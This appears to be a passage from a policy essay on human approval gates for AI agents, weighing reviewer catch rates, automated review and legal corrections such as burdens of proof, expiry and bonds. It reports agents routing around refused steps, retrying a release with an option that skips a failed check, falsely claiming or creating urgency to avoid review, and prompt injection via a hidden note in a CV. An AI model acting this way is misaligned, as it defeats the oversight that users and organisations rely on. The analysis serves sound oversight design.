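| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
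| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information seems to have helped a good deal, but it is uncertain whether the combined statement helped more than the plain log. The adjusted estimate favored the combined statement by 7.9 percentage points, with a range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each display.

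Refusing one step may not stop an agent from carrying out its plan. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described refusing several requests, after which the agent continued by another route. An injunction can forbid a defendant from causing a result by any means, but refusing a tool call blocks only one way of reaching it. Auto mode partly addresses this by involving the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

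### Claimed urgency

None of these studies measured how often agents claim that a delay would do harm, or how often people believe them. Anthropic's account of auto mode describes a related case in which a software release failed an automatic check and the agent tried again with an option that skipped it. Sometimes the pressure comes from the people who approve the actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and the need to keep moving, rather than growing trust in the agent.

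If an agent supplies its own estimate of the harm from waiting, it could avoid review by claiming a fairly small loss. For the database deletion, asking costs $5 and prevents an expected loss of $600, so any estimate above about $600 makes asking look like a mistake. An agent that reports a $1,000 loss from delay would escape review of an action that could destroy $200,000 of data.

An agent can also create real urgency, as the government did with its open construction site at the White House. If the agent takes a shop offline before asking permission to replace the database, the shop loses sales while the reviewer reads the request. The agent should ask before taking the shop offline, when waiting still does little harm.

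### How often do people catch a bad request?

High approval rates prove little by themselves. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they are evidently willing to reject some things.

Anthropic got a better measure by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

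Anthropic published these results to justify replacing such requests with its automated reviewer, so it stood to benefit from a low figure. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. But the command was obviously dangerous, and people usually take more care when they know they are being watched.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied a harder task, in which users had to notice an attack without being asked to approve anything suspicious. Their 303 participants worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, for example through a hidden note in a job applicant's CV. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong, although about three-quarters had felt confident they could spot AI risks. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and were easy to check.

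The next table applies the measured catch rates to the database deletion. The expected benefit of asking for approval is $1,000 times *r*, the reviewer's chance of catching the mistake.

| Evidence for *r* | Bad requests among those shown | *r* | Benefit of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, short description | Half | 45% | $450 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | $596 |
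| Anthropic, all testers | One per session | 13.6% | $136 |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more requests | One per session | About 5% | $50 |
| An invented, worse case | – | 1% | $10 |

The studies differ in too many ways to show exactly why the rates vary. For example, Yan's participants read plain descriptions, while Anthropic's read commands. But reviewers did worst where bad requests were rarest, and bad requests are usually rare at work.

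If *r* falls from 0.6 to 0.01, the benefit of asking falls from $600 to $10. That still exceeds the $5 cost of a request, but only slightly exceeds the $8 total once the designer adds $3 for wrongful refusals. Smaller actions are affected more. At the same error rate, asking pays for itself when the possible loss exceeds about $1,700 if *r* is 0.6, but the loss has to exceed $100,000 if *r* is 0.01. Fatigue also makes it easier to avoid review by falsely claiming urgency. With *r* at 0.05, a claimed delay cost of about $45 is enough to avoid review of the database deletion.

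In Yan's study, asking people for approval less often did not lead them to block more overreach. One group set standing rules for four kinds of action before the agent started, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action individually. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and people had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Perhaps they trusted a request more because it came from a rule they had written, but the study can't establish that. *Approve What, Exactly?* reaches a compatible conclusion from a simulation with assumed fatigue rates, in which fewer requests help only if the important ones remain.

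Better displays also have limits. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues fear that people who mostly approve an agent's work will gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. They rely largely on research into other kinds of automation, so it is unknown how quickly this would happen at an approval gate.

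Automated review did much better in Anthropic's experiment, where it blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed. If a person had reviewed everything the software let through, the extra benefit for the database deletion would have been about $5.70, hardly more than the cost of asking. That calculation applies to obviously dangerous commands. A person can add more when the decision depends on what they meant by an instruction, which is where the automated reviewer made most of its mistakes on real actions. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

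### Who decides, and on what evidence?

A precise definition of irreversibility doesn't settle who may apply it. Perez found this gap in rules about stopping AI systems that are already running. Approving an action beforehand is a different problem, so his figures don't measure how well approval gates work, but his questions about authority and evidence apply to both problems.

Perez took his incidents from a public database of reported AI harms. Claude and OpenAI's Codex, two models from rival companies, coded them without access to each other's answers. They recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether it could have been stopped. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. For the other 1,213, the models' answers matched about 80% of the time on what had happened and about 60% on what could have happened. He resolved the disagreements by a procedure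 he had fixed in advance. He also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the answers matched, and changed the coding of five.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents (about 80%), although someone could have stopped it in 340 of them. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. The rest came from companies, agencies, courts and infrastructure providers. The database collects things that went wrong and may miss stops that prevented harm, so the 80% is not the failure rate of stops in general.

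Perez then examined forty governance instruments, including laws, technical standards and company policies. Seven contained a binding requirement about stopping a system, and only three of those covered a system in operation. Even binding rules often let an interested party decide whether to stop. Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation using a high-risk system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system may create a risk even when used as instructed. The provider writes the instructions, and the Act gives the organisation no independent way to discover the risk. Perez calls this a "self-judging trigger".

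A dispute in June 2026 shows what happens when a rule leaves these questions open. The US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts. Anthropic then trained a filter against the method and had restored access by July 1.

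Both sides could agree that dangerous models should be stoppable and still disagree about this one, because no rule specified whose assessment counted or what it had to contain. An approval rule such as "ask before high-risk actions" has the same gap. After an accident, the vendor can argue that the user should have classed the action as risky, the user can argue that the agent should have, and the rule is consistent with both claims.

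### Legal corrections as design rules

Perez proposes that emergency orders to stop an AI system should state their reasons, expire unless someone shows again that they are needed, set conditions for restarting the system, and be open to prompt review. Legislatures and courts have used similar corrections to curb abuse of the irreparable harm standard. Each correction can become a rule for approval gates, though each has drawbacks.

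#### Specific findings

Approval requests could include facts that someone can check, such as which records the agent will delete, when anyone last restored the backup, and what the user originally asked for, instead of just "This action is irreversible. Allow?" This is the best-supported fix, since adding the exact action, the user's instructions and the history to requests reduced approval of bad ones from 55.0% to 32.5%.

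It also more than doubled the reading time and raised the volunteers' reported workload from 27 to 44 on a 100-point scale. That is too much time and effort for hundreds of requests a day. The software that supplies the facts can also miss violations. In the same study, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so about one in nine would never have reached the reviewer's screen. Specific findings reduce vagueness and make splitting easier to see, but they help only if the reviewer reads them.

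#### The burden of proof

Anyone who wants an action to skip approval should have to prove that it is safe. A tool maker would have to show that the action can be undone, and an agent that claims urgency would have to point to an emergency step that the designer had already listed. Missing evidence would count against the exception. The tracking software in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* similarly labels an action "unknown" when its record is incomplete, and the cautious version that the researchers tested blocks those actions.

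This makes empty labels much less useful, but it produces more requests, because many harmless tools will lack proof. If the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment came from the number of requests, then 50 extra requests about harmless tools would reduce the value of asking about the database from $170 to $50. This is also hardest on small developers who can't pay for testing. A demonstration covers only the conditions of the test, as the unfinished merge in Git showed.

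#### Expiry dates

A restraining order issued without notice lasts only days, but a user who clicks "don't ask again" may grant a permission that outlasts the reason for it. The permission could instead expire at the end of the task or the working day. Some coding agents already distinguish between approving an action once and approving it for a session or longer.

Expiry limits the damage from a label that was right when written but has since become wrong. A developer with 20 standing permissions that lapse weekly would answer 20 more requests a week, which would cost about $10 at 50 cents each and leave somewhat less attention for other requests. Many people would probably renew the permissions without thinking. An expiry date doesn't prevent an irreversible action on the first day. It also matters less for people like Yan's participants, who chose "allow" for only 10 of their 140 rules.

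#### Bonds and insurance

A maker who labels a tool safe to run without approval could guarantee to pay for the harm if the label is wrong. If the guarantee is $50,000 and one call in a million causes a loss of that size, the guarantee costs the maker 5 cents a call on average. If one call in a thousand does, it costs $50 a call. A maker who knows the label is false would therefore be more reluctant to offer the guarantee than to apply a label that costs nothing.

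The vendor should pay under the guarantee even if the user approved the action. Otherwise it could avoid paying by asking the user to approve every action. But a guaranteed user has less reason to read requests carefully, and the parties would argue about whether the tool, the agent or the instruction caused the loss. Guarantees also have the same limits as injunction bonds. They favour companies that can afford them, and they can't undo a leaked secret or a missed appointment. None of these studies tested guarantees, so the case for them rests on reasoning about incentives.

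#### Review of past decisions

An organisation could regularly check a sample of what its reviewers approved and what its standing rules let through. It could also plant harmless fake requests, as Anthropic did, to measure *r* instead of assuming it. If one reviewer catches 3 of 20 planted requests, the estimated *r* is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 38%. Pooling results across a team would narrow the range. Planted requests also take up reviewers' attention, and reviewers may resent them.

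*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors, eventually from outside the company, check whether the people who approve AI-driven research understand the system they are approving. It reports that human review comments have become significantly rarer in open-source AI projects. This could be because the code is better or because reviewers are reading less of it, and an audit could help determine which.

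Later review is the only one of these corrections that can catch a vendor that asks for approval too often, a maker whose labels keep proving wrong, or a series of small steps that nobody connected at the time. Reviewers must be independent of whoever benefits from the label and have records that the agent can't edit. An appeal can lift a bad injunction while it still matters, but a review of past approvals comes too late to recall an email the agent has already sent, though it can change the rule for future actions.
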